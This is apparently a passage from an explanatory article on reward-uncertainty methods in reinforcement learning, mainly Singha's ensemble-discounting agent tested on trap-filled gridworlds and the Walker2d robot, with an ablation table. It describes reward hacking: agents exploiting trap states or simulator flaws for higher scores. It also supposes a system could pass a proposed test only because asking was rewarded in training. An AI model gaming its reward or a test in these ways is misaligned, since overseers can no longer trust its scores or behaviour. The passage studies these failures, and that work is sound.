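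The discounting agent avoided the traps but earned little reward on the largest grid. Its average was 1.23, which Singha attributes to that avoidance, whereas an agent that walked straight to the goal would have earned about 8. On the smallest grid, discounting raised the true return but left it negative, at −4.0 compared with −19.8 for ordinary learning. The paper gives the remaining gap between observed and true return as 3.2, but the averages it reports, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

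Tests with parts of the method removed show how much depends on the decision rule:

| Version | Trap visits per episode |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 16.2 |
| Measures both kinds of disagreement but ignores them when acting | 13.5 |
| Discounts for rater disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounts for model disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounts for both | about 0 |

An agent that measured its uncertainty but didn't use the measurement behaved almost the same as one that never measured it. This fits the claim that uncertainty doesn't restrain an agent unless the agent has some mechanism for acting on it.

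The simulated raters made the task easier than it would be in practice. One of the three gave much noisier ratings at the traps than elsewhere, so disagreement marked the places the agent was supposed to avoid. Real people may all be deceived in the same way and agree with one another. Singha acknowledges that the method needs testing with human raters, and that keeping several estimates makes training take two to three times as much computation.

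Singha also ran the method on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. On Walker2d, ordinary methods scored about 350, while the discounting agent stayed near 110. A separate policy with a penalty for jerky joint movements had averaged 108, which Singha took as the level of normal walking. The higher scores may well have come from exploiting flaws in the simulator, but a score close to 108 doesn't by itself prove that the discounting agent walked properly.

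### Whose uncertainty it is

In all these methods the uncertainty starts with the designer, who doesn't trust the training signal. A language model trained with Hahami and colleagues' formula receives a single number for each answer, and a reward of 4.5 is the same whether it came from a mean of 5 and a variance of 1 or from a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 0. If training gives the model a goal, that goal could be to maximise the adjusted reward, without any doubt about whether the reward is right. The max-min method is similar, because the search for the worst reward function takes place during training and the finished agent doesn't need to repeat it.

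Singha's agent keeps its estimates and uses them whenever it acts, so it is uncertain how much reward an action will bring and is more cautious. It cannot consider whether a different objective might be the right one, or ask anyone about it.

An experiment could test for that kind of doubt more directly. The uncertain agent with the metal would have given up some of it for a reliable answer. Researchers could let a trained system give up some of its reward to find out what people want, and see whether it does so more often when its instructions leave the objective unclear. None of the three papers includes a test like this. A system might pass only because asking questions was rewarded in training, so researchers would have to test it in situations where asking had never been rewarded.
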